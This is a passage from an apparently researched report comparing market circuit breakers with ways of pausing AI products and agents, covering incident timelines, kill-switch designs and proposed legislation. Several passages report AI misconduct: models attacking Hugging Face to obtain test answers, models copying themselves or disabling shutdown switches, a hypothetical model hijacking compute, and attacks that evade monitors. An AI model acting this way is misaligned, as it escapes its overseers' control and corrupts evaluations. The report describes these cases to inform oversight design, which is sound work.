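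*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) was an early theoretical treatment of this rush. It shows that traders who bring their sales forward can make prices more variable, although the halt is meant to make them less so. In the paper's model of two markets for the same asset, traders who fear a halt move to the smaller market, and the price swings shift there too.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, model how the fear of a halt changes prices. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot sell them during a halt, so they cut their holdings as one becomes likely. The price then moves toward what the more pessimistic investors will pay. In the model, price swings grow sharply near the threshold, large falls become more likely and trading surges. Market data support these predictions. According to an earlier abstract of the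 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker hurts investors as a group if they trade mainly to share risk, because it blocks useful trades, but can help them if they trade mainly on irrational beliefs.

The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020. On March 11 the index fell 6.07% and then rebounded without triggering the 7% halt. On March 16 it fell as much as 12.18%, short of the 13% threshold. But a magnet effect would make the index fall faster as it neared a threshold, and the day's low is little evidence of speed. The index fell at least 6% on five days that month and reached 7% on four of them, which is consistent with a magnet effect but could also happen in any panic. On three of those four days it crossed 7% so soon after the opening that traders had little time to rush. March 2020 is therefore weak evidence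 either way.

Events in China suggest more strongly that an approaching halt can speed up selling. The American report quotes an SEC advisory group as saying that selling there intensified near the 7% threshold as people tried to trade before the market closed. After the first halt, at 5%, prices had to fall only two more points to end trading for the day. Some observers of the 1997 halts in New York also complained that the thresholds were too close together. Under the present American rules, the first halt lasts 15 minutes and the next threshold is six points away, so traders have much less reason to hurry. The Working Group draws no conclusion about the American 20% threshold, which also closes the market for the day, because the index has never reached it under these rules.

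*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering a halt based on how violently prices are moving instead of how far they have fallen. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect. Traders could still anticipate such a halt, but they would have no fixed trigger price to trade ahead of.

### Choosing the terms of a halt

A threshold should be tripped rarely enough that it signals something unusual. The S&P 500 has fallen 7% below the previous close on only 16 days since 1962, about once every four years on average. Exchanges could calculate this because they had decades of prices. A developer who sets a threshold for an AI product that changes every few weeks has no comparable record, and should expect to get the level wrong at first, as the exchanges did. The developer should at least avoid their mistake of using a fixed count, because a limit of 200 harms a day becomes twice as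 strict when the number of users doubles.

The right length for a halt depends on who has to respond. A five-second pause during the 2010 Flash Crash gave trading programs enough time to send new orders, but it was too short for a person to do anything. Exchanges shortened their first-level market-wide halt from an hour in 1988 to 30 minutes in 1996 and 15 minutes after the Flash Crash, partly because better technology let them gather orders faster. None of these halts would give engineers time to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, since Knight Capital's staff had not found theirs after 45 minutes.

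The scope of a halt is harder to set, because whatever keeps running may depend on what has stopped. In 2015, for example, traders needed share prices to value funds. CME Group now reopens its futures five minutes before the stock market so that investors have a price to go by. It has also added smaller halts, such as a two-minute pause in overnight trading of S&P 500 futures if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour, well short of the 7% limit.

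In the US, no trader or listed company can waive a market-wide halt, and the exchanges need the SEC's approval to change the rules. This is much stricter than the system at Citigroup in 2022, where a trader could dismiss the warnings. But someone must be able to suspend a circuit breaker that is doing damage, as China's regulator did within days of its launch. That power is safest with a body that neither profits from continued trading nor has to meet a deadline.

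Restarting trading needs as much preparation as stopping it. Exchanges rehearse market-wide halts four times a year. While preparing a rehearsal in 2019, they found that they had different plans for opening the day after a 20% fall. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month of the four halts.

### Proposals to halt AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents buy services from one another. Its concern is that many agents working together could become dangerous even if each is harmless alone. The breakers would respond to sudden jumps in trading frequency, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents building new tools unusually fast. A mild response would raise the cost of each transaction or slow particular agents down. The most severe would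 pause all "non-essential" activity until somebody had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

The restart rule improves on the one markets use. A stock exchange reopens after a fixed time, even if nobody understands the fall, because buyers may return by themselves. A faulty agent would still be faulty after 15 minutes. But this rule can keep a harmless system closed for days if nobody can explain the signal, so it needs enough investigators on call. It would also be difficult to decide which agents are "non-essential". Most owners would call their own agents essential, so the operator would need a list of essential agents before the emergency. The list would include an agent that confirms hospital deliveries, but not one that negotiates over advertising.

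Tomašev and colleagues add that stopping one agent isn't enough if it has already delegated work to others. The system would have to track every task an agent passes on, so that a halt reaches them all, and be able to resume the work safely after a false alarm. CME's one-minute delay in 2020 shows that a halt can fail to take effect everywhere at once, even among a few organizations that rehearse it together.

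*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written by the Gradient Institute and published by the Australian government's AI Safety Institute in August 2026, describes a hypothetical market in which agents shop for insurance or electricity on behalf of consumers. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a huge number of agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move to the next seller. To damp such cycles, the paper recommends a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, backed by monitoring and tiered circuit breakers.

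The delay would have to differ between agents. If 100,000 agents decide to switch and each waits exactly a day, the same rush happens a day later, based on day-old prices, which can make this kind of cycle worse. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to a week, about 600 switch every hour and the seller can adjust gradually, though some customers pay the old price for several more days.

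For breakers that protect a shared resource, such as a pool of computing credits, the framework would also keep the thresholds secret so that agents cannot game them. This could weaken the magnet effect, which may well arise among agents because one scored on completed purchases gains by buying before the market stops. But agents that experience several halts could work out roughly where the threshold lies, and secrecy makes it harder for honest users to plan and for outsiders to check that the operator applies the rule fairly. A trigger based on the speed of change might work better without secrecy.

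The Bank of England is still asking questions. In *Agents of change*, a speech on June 30, deputy governor Breeden (2026) raises the possibility of breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Breeden says trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for low-risk work such as research. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features make AI agents follow one another.

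Market halts already stop AI traders, because the exchange stops matching all orders, whoever sent them. A halt aimed only at AI agents would let people continue to trade, but the exchange would have to identify the agents' orders, and the halt could remove buyers as well as sellers. The withdrawal of automated buyers contributed to the 2010 flash crash. A broker with labeled agent accounts could impose this kind of halt more easily than an exchange, though only on its own customers.

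### Which AI deployments resemble a market

A stock market has three advantages that make halts practical. Everyone can see one price, a few exchanges acting together can stop all trading, and they can sometimes cancel trades afterward. AI deployments vary in how many of these they share:

| Setting | One public signal? | Who can stop everyone? | Can anyone cancel the actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
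| Stock market | Yes, the index | The exchanges | Sometimes |
| Assistant on its developer's servers | No | The developer | No, as users have read the answers |
| One company's fleet of agents | No, though the company can add up spending | The company | Some, through refunds and backups |
| Marketplace for many companies' agents | Partly, its prices and volumes | The operator, within the marketplace | Within an agreed period |
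| Agents on the open internet | No | Nobody | Seldom |

A marketplace for AI agents comes closest to a trading exchange. Its operator sees every transaction, can refuse to process any of them and can write cancellation rights into the terms of use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends cancellation periods for valuable commitments. Without them, a company that wants to undo its agent's deal with another company's agent has to negotiate or go to court, and both are far slower than the agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe sandbox economies, which are marketplaces deliberately separated from the open internet and from real financial systems. The separation would make a full halt possible, but they acknowledge that it also makes the agents less useful.

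The developer of the assistant in the running example can stop every conversation but lacks a good signal for when to do so. An exchange has an excellent signal in its prices, although on some days a sharp move may reflect real news. The developer's best substitute is to compare the rate of confirmed harms in the new version with the rate in the old one. In a small release, the difference takes about a day to become clear, so an automatic halt that acts within seconds gains little from its speed.

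On the open internet, neither condition holds. An agent may run on one company's model, another's servers and a third's payment system, and each company can stop only its own part. If anyone can download the model, even its developer cannot stop the copies, whatever legal powers a government may have over the developer. Users may also switch to an assistant with weaker safeguards when theirs will not work, just as Subrahmanyam's traders switch to the smaller market when they fear a halt in the larger one.

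### What an abrupt halt costs

A stock market halt does little harm to most people, because their orders go unfilled and few investors need to trade in a particular quarter of an hour. People may depend on an AI service much more directly.

At 10 million conversations a day, stopping the assistant for 15 minutes interrupts about 104,000 of them. The faulty version would have harmed about 10 people in those 15 minutes, so the halt does more harm than it prevents if more than 1 in 10,000 of the interrupted users are harmed because they could not get help. That is possible if, say, 1% of the conversations are with people in a mental health crisis, because just over 1,000 such people would be cut off mid-conversation. If everyone were switched to the old version instead, about one person would be harmed and nobody would be cut off. Unlike an exchange, which cannot return to an earlier version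 of the market, a developer usually has an earlier model and should make switching to it the automatic response wherever it can.

Agents that take actions need a different kind of halt, because freezing every agent instantly could leave thousands of tasks half finished. An agent stopped after canceling a family's flights but before booking new ones would leave them without a flight home. The CME pause is a better model because traders could still change and cancel orders while the exchange completed no trades. A marketplace could likewise let agents read, plan and undo recent steps during a halt while holding back new purchases and messages. For tasks that are dangerous to leave incomplete, the developer would have to decide beforehand which steps an agent may finish.

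Releasing all the held actions at once could trip the breaker again, as happened to some funds within a minute of reopening in 2015. An operator could instead restart 1% of agents and watch them before restarting more, as in any staged rollout. But agents that depend on one another's work would have to restart together, or the first group would be waiting for work from agents that were still halted.

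Longer halts require somebody else to take over the work. Breeden asks whether, when a cyberattack disrupts a bank, another institution should be able to provide its basic functions, as in a Ukrainian program that began in 2022. She also asks whether the most important firms need completely separate backup systems. The same questions apply to a hospital or a payment company that runs on AI agents. Its operator will hesitate to arm a breaker that would shut down the service entirely, and staff who know that nothing can replace the service will be tempted to set the threshold too high.

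## From detection to pause: the record of AI products

Companies have stopped most of their faulty AI products manually, usually after outsiders complained. This has taken from less than a day to more than a month, and companies have ended obvious faults much sooner than subtle ones.

### How long eleven faults lasted

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) reports that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Google withdrew an AI feature from Google Earth after a day and Meta withdrew a photo tool from Instagram after a week.

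Anthropic has published the most detailed dates. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describe three faults that its assistant Claude had in 2025. Its coding tool, Claude Code, had three more in 2026. A dash in the table marks an unknown date.

| Fault | Release | First sign | Decision and stop | Time to stop | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
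| Tay: abusive posts | March 2016 | Within hours | Same day | 16 hours | Never |
| Galactica: invented facts | November 2022 | Within three days | Third day | 3 days | Never |
| GPT-4o: flattery | April 24, 2025 | Testers' doubts before release | Decision April 27, rollback April 28–29 | 5 days | April 29 |
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | Complaints in August | Fix September 4 | 30 days | September 18 |
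| Claude: stray foreign characters | August 25, 2025 | Complaints in August | Rollback September 2 | 8 days | September 2 |
| Claude: poor choice of words | August 25, 2025 | Complaints in August | Rollbacks September 4–12 | 10–18 days | September 12 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | Complaints soon after | Reversal April 7 | 34 days | April 7 |
| Claude Code: lost track of its reasoning | March 26, 2026 | — | Fix April 10 | 15 days | April 10 |
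| Claude Code: answers too short | April 16, 2026 | — | Reversal April 20 | 4 days | April 20 |
| Google Earth: AI feature | Mid-2026 | Within a day | — | 1 day | — |
| Instagram: photo tool | Mid-2026 | Within a week | — | 7 days | — |

The median is seven days, compared with four in the running example. At 1,000 harms a day, the three extra days would add 3,000 harms. Only OpenAI gave separate dates for its decision and the stop, so the table doesn't show how long staff at the other companies debated.

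### A stop in hours, one in days and one in weeks

Microsoft's chatbot Tay talked with people on Twitter, and users soon got it to post racist abuse. Anyone could read the posts, so outsiders detected the fault without any monitoring system. Most of the 16 hours Tay was online probably passed before Microsoft judged the posts bad enough to end the experiment. Switching Tay off was easy because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, it had not been online long enough for other products to depend on it.

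Anthropic caused the four-day fault in Claude Code on April 16, 2026, when it added an instruction to the system prompt to keep final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline in quality. But the company was already investigating complaints about earlier changes, and its engineers ran broader tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction at once.

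The company took nearly all of the four days to detect the fault. Its own tests found it, but staff ran those tests because users had complained about other problems. Without those complaints, the instruction might have stayed in place much longer.

The 30-day fault began on August 5, 2025, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers made the error far more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31.

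If the share of requests misdirected averaged 8% from August 29 until the fix on September 4, about 70% of all misdirected requests came in those six days. The fault reached more users before anyone knew it existed. A small release protects people only while it stays small, so developers need to check that unrelated changes haven't enlarged it.

Detection was again the longest part of the lag. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so standard tests missed the decline. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic had no clear way to match them with recent changes, and staff did not immediately connect them to the traffic change made that day. A dated list of all changes, including those that seem harmless, would have given staff a short list of possible causes.

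Sometimes the slowest step is deciding to reverse a change. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Users soon complained that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company did not reverse the change until April 7. The change was deliberate, and the company's tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, so staff could easily have seen the complaints as a matter of taste.

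### Incidents missing from the record

The table includes only faults that somebody noticed, stopped and made public. It omits faults that are still running, whether because nobody has noticed them or because a company has decided to tolerate them, since their lags have no end date. If there were nine such faults, each already older than 34 days, the median lag for all 20 would be about 32 days instead of seven.

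The record is also biased in the other direction, because a company whose monitoring catches a fault within ten minutes has little reason to announce it. Public cases therefore probably exaggerate how often outsiders find faults first. Still, in the seven cases where the company has explained what happened, users' complaints led it to the fault. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted its 2025 faults went unnoticed internally for too long.

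Six of the eleven faults come from Anthropic because it publishes detailed accounts, so the count is not evidence that its products fail more often. The sample is also a poor guide to how quickly companies would respond to severe harm. Most of these faults produced worse or embarrassing answers. A company might act much faster if people were dying, or much more slowly if admitting the fault exposed it to lawsuits.

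### Responses short of a shutdown

A company that can only leave a product running or switch it off may hesitate to do either. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe milder responses, which they call deployment corrections. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe and applies them to the assistant in the running example.

| Response | Examples | Effect on the assistant's harm |
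|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an abusive account, or admit only approved customers | Blocking accounts does little, because the users are not at fault |
| Restrict frequency | Cap prompts per hour | Falls roughly in line with use |
| Restrict features | Filter outputs, shorten the model's memory of a conversation, or limit its autonomy | Falls if the filter recognizes bad advice |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off web access and other tools | Falls sharply if the harm is concentrated in one use |
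| Shut down | Remove the model from the market, cut its power, or destroy it | Stops, but everyone loses the service |

Developers can combine these responses. For example, a company that finds that its model helps people design a dangerous pathogen could keep the model available to approved, safety-critical customers and move everyone else to an older one. If all of the assistant's extra harm falls on people in a mental health crisis, its developer could send only their conversations to the old version. If the developer could identify those conversations, this would remove the extra harm while affecting 1% of all conversations.

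O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing these measures before an incident. A developer would write down what triggers each response and who may order it, and agree with customers on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. This would speed up the decision to respond, but not the detection of the problem. The framework also applies only to models the developer still controls.

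One of their hypothetical cases shows how easily a trigger can fail. A model hijacks requests meant for other copies of itself to gain computing power. From 1 to 2 a.m., about 15% of responses are unrelated to what users asked, and over the next hour the share rises to 30%. The developer's system automatically restricts access if 3% of responses are unsatisfactory.

Only a tenth of the bad responses reach a person who can rate them. If the limit is a share of all responses, bad ratings can therefore reach at most 1.5% in the first hour and 3% by the end of the second, even if all of those people complain. At the 0.6% rating rate that Nam and colleagues found among Google developers, bad ratings would never reach the limit. The developer would do better to measure the share of ratings that are negative.

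In the same case, the automatic restriction exempts a small group of essential customers, who keep receiving wrong responses. The exemption makes sense when the danger comes from malicious users, but when the model itself is faulty, these may be the customers who most need to stop using it. The developer should then move them to their fallback first.

By 5 a.m., four hours after the trouble began, staff have worked out that somebody or something has hijacked the requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the written plan lets the team leader on duty shut the model down without them. A company without such a plan could easily have waited until morning to do so.

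### Stopping agents in the middle of a task

A chatbot can do no new harm once its developer stops the model, but an agent may have delegated work to sub-agents or started other tasks that continue without it. For example, a program it launched may keep running on a rented server, and an email it scheduled may still go out.

The order in which an operator stops an agent and its sub-agents matters. Suppose a purchasing agent has given work to five sub-agents. If the operator stops the sub-agents first, the main agent may treat their tasks as failed and create five replacements. If the operator stops only the main agent, the sub-agents keep buying. It would be safer to block the creation of new sub-agents first, next withdraw the whole group's credentials (passwords and digital passes), and then stop each program.

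Credentials also affect how fast a stop takes effect, because some remain valid until they expire, even after the operator has canceled the account behind them. With 24-hour credentials, the agents could go on buying for up to a day. Ten-minute credentials would reduce this to ten minutes, but the agents would have to renew them 144 times a day, and all work would stop if the renewal system failed.

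Commercial products have begun to offer such controls. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company's account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the block works even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for systems that check credentials through MuleSoft, but the block would not stop an agent that had obtained a password elsewhere.

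A broad stop is more likely to include the faulty agent, but it also interrupts healthy ones. If one agent in an account of 1,000 is faulty, stopping the account halts 999 healthy agents too. To stop fewer agents, the operator has to know which one caused the damage. That can be difficult, as it was in 2012 when Knight Capital's staff could not work out which part of their system was trading.

Pausing an agent becomes harder once it leaves its operator's systems. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026) list what someone must establish before ordering a stop: where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A developer can block the access of a criminal who is misusing its commercial model, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's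 knowledge may require several organizations to act together.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had done something like this during a test of their hacking skills. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, the models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test's answers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for that period and introduced new monitoring. An automated system should now alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation.

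OpenAI's rule speeds up the decision because staff don't have to prove that a system is dangerous before pausing it, as they do at many companies. Anyone who wants to keep the system running has to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, staff pause it. The rule suits training runs because a needless pause delays the company's work and costs it money but doesn't interrupt service to customers. It would be harder to apply to a product that hospitals rely on.

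The two half-hours add up to an hour at most, but in that hour a fleet of 1,000 agents that each act every ten seconds would take 360,000 actions. OpenAI said in its published account that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, in which case a response within an hour would have been soon enough. But a company that designs a monitor after an incident knows what to look for, and the next incident may look different.

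The monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, which does not always reflect what drives its behavior. Monitors can also miss things. Scribner reports that Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitors ten times each. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times. The attacks were designed to be hard to detect, so the results do not give a detection rate for ordinary faults. They do suggest that pausing an agent within an hour of an alert offers little protection if the agent hides what it is doing.

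### Who inside a company may order a stop

The people best placed to stop a product often have reasons to wait. O'Brien and colleagues note that withdrawing a model can lose a company revenue, damage its reputation when customers' software breaks, and expose it to legal claims if its contracts promise a certain level of service. Customers may also move to a competitor, including one that takes fewer precautions. These risks grow as more businesses build on a model. Tay and Galactica were both newly released, so their quick withdrawals are a poor guide to how fast a company would withdraw a model used by thousands of other firms.

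Contracts can remove some of this pressure. A developer can reserve the right to withdraw a model in an emergency, require customers in critical industries to keep a backup, and promise refunds in advance. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that developers pool money in a mutual fund, as shipowners do, to cover part of a member's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The fund would need rules to keep careless developers from passing the cost of their mistakes on to the others.

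Letting more people order a stop can also reduce delay. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord to pause work, and Amazon lets customer service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. Giving many people this power makes a missed stop less likely but a needless one more likely. If each of ten people independently has a 50% chance of recognizing a serious fault, the chance that at least one does is 99.9%. But if each also has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm in a given week, the product stops needlessly about one week in five.

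Drug trials separate the power to stop from the power to restart. During the COVID-19 vaccine trials, a company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill. The board then investigated and recommended whether to resume, and regulators reviewed its recommendation. This arrangement would suit AI products because a wrong stop does limited damage if people can reverse it quickly, and an independent reviewer can resist a company's wish to restart too soon. Restarting this way can be slow, however. AstraZeneca, for example, needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial.

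### The AI Kill Switch Act

Governments can already stop some AI products through licensing. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise, 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states two days later. The United States has no similar license for general-purpose AI models.

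In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would give the federal government comparable power over the largest models. The bill, which has not become law, would cover commercial AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Companies would have to be able to suspend individual users, cut off all access and shut the system down.

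The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after any of four kinds of incident, unless it happened during structured testing:

- the system causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through behavior nobody intended;
- something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
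- humans lose control of the system, which the bill defines as its pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The harm threshold applies only to the first of these. The definition of lost control is so broad that it could arguably include a coding agent that cheats on a test its user wanted it to pass honestly. But the bill requires any order to be proportionate, so the Secretary could not reasonably shut down a major model over one cheating agent.

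Ordinary harms would reach the threshold late. A version of the assistant that gave fatal advice once a day would take ten days on average to cause ten deaths. If the developer recognized this immediately but took the full 15 days the bill allows for reporting an incident, another 15 people would die before it had to tell the government. In practice, linking the deaths to the assistant would take longer, and the bill does not make clear whether deaths in separate conversations count together.

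The emergency power also applies only once the Secretary determines that an incident "has occurred", so evidence that one is likely would not be enough. The bill partly makes up for this by directing the department to consider requiring graduated responses when there is a credible risk. These responses resemble measures that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, including slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

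A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to court. Asking would not suspend the order, which is sensible because otherwise any company could delay compliance for several days by objecting. Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its model would take in about $137 million a day, so it might find the fine cheaper than a shutdown. The Attorney General could also seek a court order, which may be a stronger deterrent.

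Bambauer and Nguyen argue in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. The danger is real, since anyone who stole control of the switch, or forged an order to use it, could turn off a service that hospitals and power companies need. But a company that can update a model can already switch it off, so attackers have that target now. The bill would mainly add a channel for government orders, which would need strong authentication.

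TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the related concern that businesses would lose a service they depend on. The bill directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Its graduated measures include moving to a backup system, but the bill does not require customers to have one.

A switch may also fail when a model resists. Semafor points out that capable models could copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that developers have caught models attempting all three. This is a strong reason not to rely on the switch alone, but it does less to justify going without one, because most of the faults in the record involved no resistance.

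*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) criticizes proposals for leaving unclear who would use a switch, what it would stop and when. This bill specifies who would use it and largely specifies when. What it should stop is harder to settle in advance because that depends on where the faulty system is running.

Cutting the electricity is a poor last resort for stopping an AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. Officials might not know which data center to disconnect, and in two recent events backup power kept data centers running after they lost grid power. The paper criticizes current proposals for focusing on who makes the decision and neglecting how to carry it out. Rehearsals would address part of this problem, as they have for stock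 exchanges.

California is considering its own requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom's September order revived the idea of a kill switch from a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The British government rejected calls for a kill switch that same month, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The latter title reflects the fact that a national switch cannot stop a system running in another country.

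### Reporting deadlines

Laws already require some developers to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice suggests specific deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

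These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or its own role in it, so they do not shorten detection, which was the longest part of several lags above. A 15-day limit would also seldom help anyone stop a fault in time. Eight of the eleven faults in the table ended within 15 days of release, though few, if any, were serious enough to fall under these laws. Such reports are more useful to other developers, who may unknowingly have the same fault. The 24-hour and two-day limits could help authorities intervene while harm continues, but only if an official reads the report promptly and has the power to act on it.

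## Releasing the fix

The rollout stages that slow the spread of a fault also slow the release of its fix. If a company skips them, any new fault in the fix will reach all users at once.

Suppose the faulty assistant is handling all 10 million conversations a day when the developer finishes a fix. The developer releases the fix to 1% of traffic for three days and to 10% for three more, as it might with any new version. The faulty version harms 990 people a day during the first stage and 900 a day during the second, a total of 5,670 before the fix reaches everyone.

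The table compares four ways to release the fix, counting all harms over the same six days. In the middle column, the fix is as safe as the old version. In the last column, the fix harms a user in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, ten times the rate of the fault it was meant to repair. Staff notice the problem after a day and return to whatever was running before.

| Release of the fix | Harms if the fix works | Harms if the fix is bad |
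|---|---|---|
| Three days at 1%, three at 10% | 5,703 | 6,090 |
| One day at 10%, then everyone | 1,410 | 6,900 |
| Everyone at once | 600 | 15,000 |
| Rollback first, then three days at 1% and three at 10% | 600 | 699 |

A small, slow canary normally protects the people outside it, but when the release is a fix, those people are still using the harmful version. Running the fix at 10% for one day is therefore much better than the slow release unless the fix is very likely to be bad. It is also better than releasing to everyone at once if the chance of a bad fix is more than 1 in 11.

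Rolling back first nearly removes the dilemma, but the developer needs a safe version to return to and must know what to roll back.

### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company already released new software in stages, first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. If monitoring detected an anomaly, Cloudflare's systems could reverse the release automatically. Configuration changes, which alter the settings and data that the software uses, skipped these stages and reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare valued this speed because attackers change their tactics quickly.

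Cloudflare (2025) traces the first outage, on November 18, to a change that engineers made to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change made a routine query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of the file it generated. The file lists the traits that a machine learning model uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. Cloudflare's software had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. When it received a file with more than 200, it crashed instead of ignoring the file, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

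An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customer traffic, but finding the cause took about two hours. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it worldwide. Because engineers were updating the database gradually, some files were good and others bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also happened to go down, making an attack seem more likely.

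The team first focused on a storage service that was showing symptoms. By 13:37 it was confident that the file was the cause and began working to restore an earlier one. It stopped the creation of new files at 14:24 and had a good file in place worldwide by 14:30. Most traffic then recovered, but a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard, and the last services did not recover until 17:06.

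The second outage, on December 5, began with an effort to protect customers from a serious vulnerability that researchers had disclosed in React, a popular framework for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were enlarging the memory in which its firewall inspects requests, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, so that it could protect more customers. While releasing this change in stages, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They turned the tool off through the global configuration system, which does not release changes in stages.

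Cloudflare's engineers followed the standard procedure and turned off the tool with a kill switch that had worked in earlier incidents. But nobody had ever used the switch on this type of rule, and in an older version of the company's software it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The program skipped the rule as instructed, then looked for the rule's results and failed because there were none. Websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the change.

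The React vulnerability was urgent, but turning off an internal tool could probably have waited ten minutes. Automated alerts came three minutes after the change. If Cloudflare had first sent the change to a random 1% of servers and waited ten minutes, it would have disrupted about 0.3% of traffic. An emergency can make every related change feel urgent, so staff should ask whether each one needs to skip the staged rollout.

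Recovery was slower in both cases because Cloudflare's access controls kept staff from some of the tools they needed, and some internal systems depended on services that had failed. In November, customers who were not already logged in could not reach the dashboard to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was down. An AI developer would have the same problem if its engineers needed a model to diagnose and repair that same model.

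### What Cloudflare built afterward

By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Most internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network at once. If a new configuration file is unreadable, the software should keep using the last good one. Google gives its engineers similar advice and says a person should approve suspicious data before the system uses it.

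If no good file is available, Cloudflare decides separately for each service whether to let traffic through with reduced functions or to block it. Letting traffic through makes sense for the bot detector, because a few hours of unwanted bots do less damage than taking customers' websites offline. An AI developer might make the opposite choice for a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons.

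The company also created backup access to 18 key services. The earlier emergency routes offered few tools, and only a handful of people could use them. More than 200 people practiced using the new routes in a drill on April 7, 2026. Wider emergency access gives attackers more accounts to steal, but a route that only a few people know how to use may be no help in an emergency.

The reform work itself caused an outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe an attempt to automate the risky manual task of removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The new program was supposed to request a list of the blocks awaiting deletion, but because of a bug in the request, it received a list of all the blocks and began deleting them. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306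 blocks, making the services on them unreachable.

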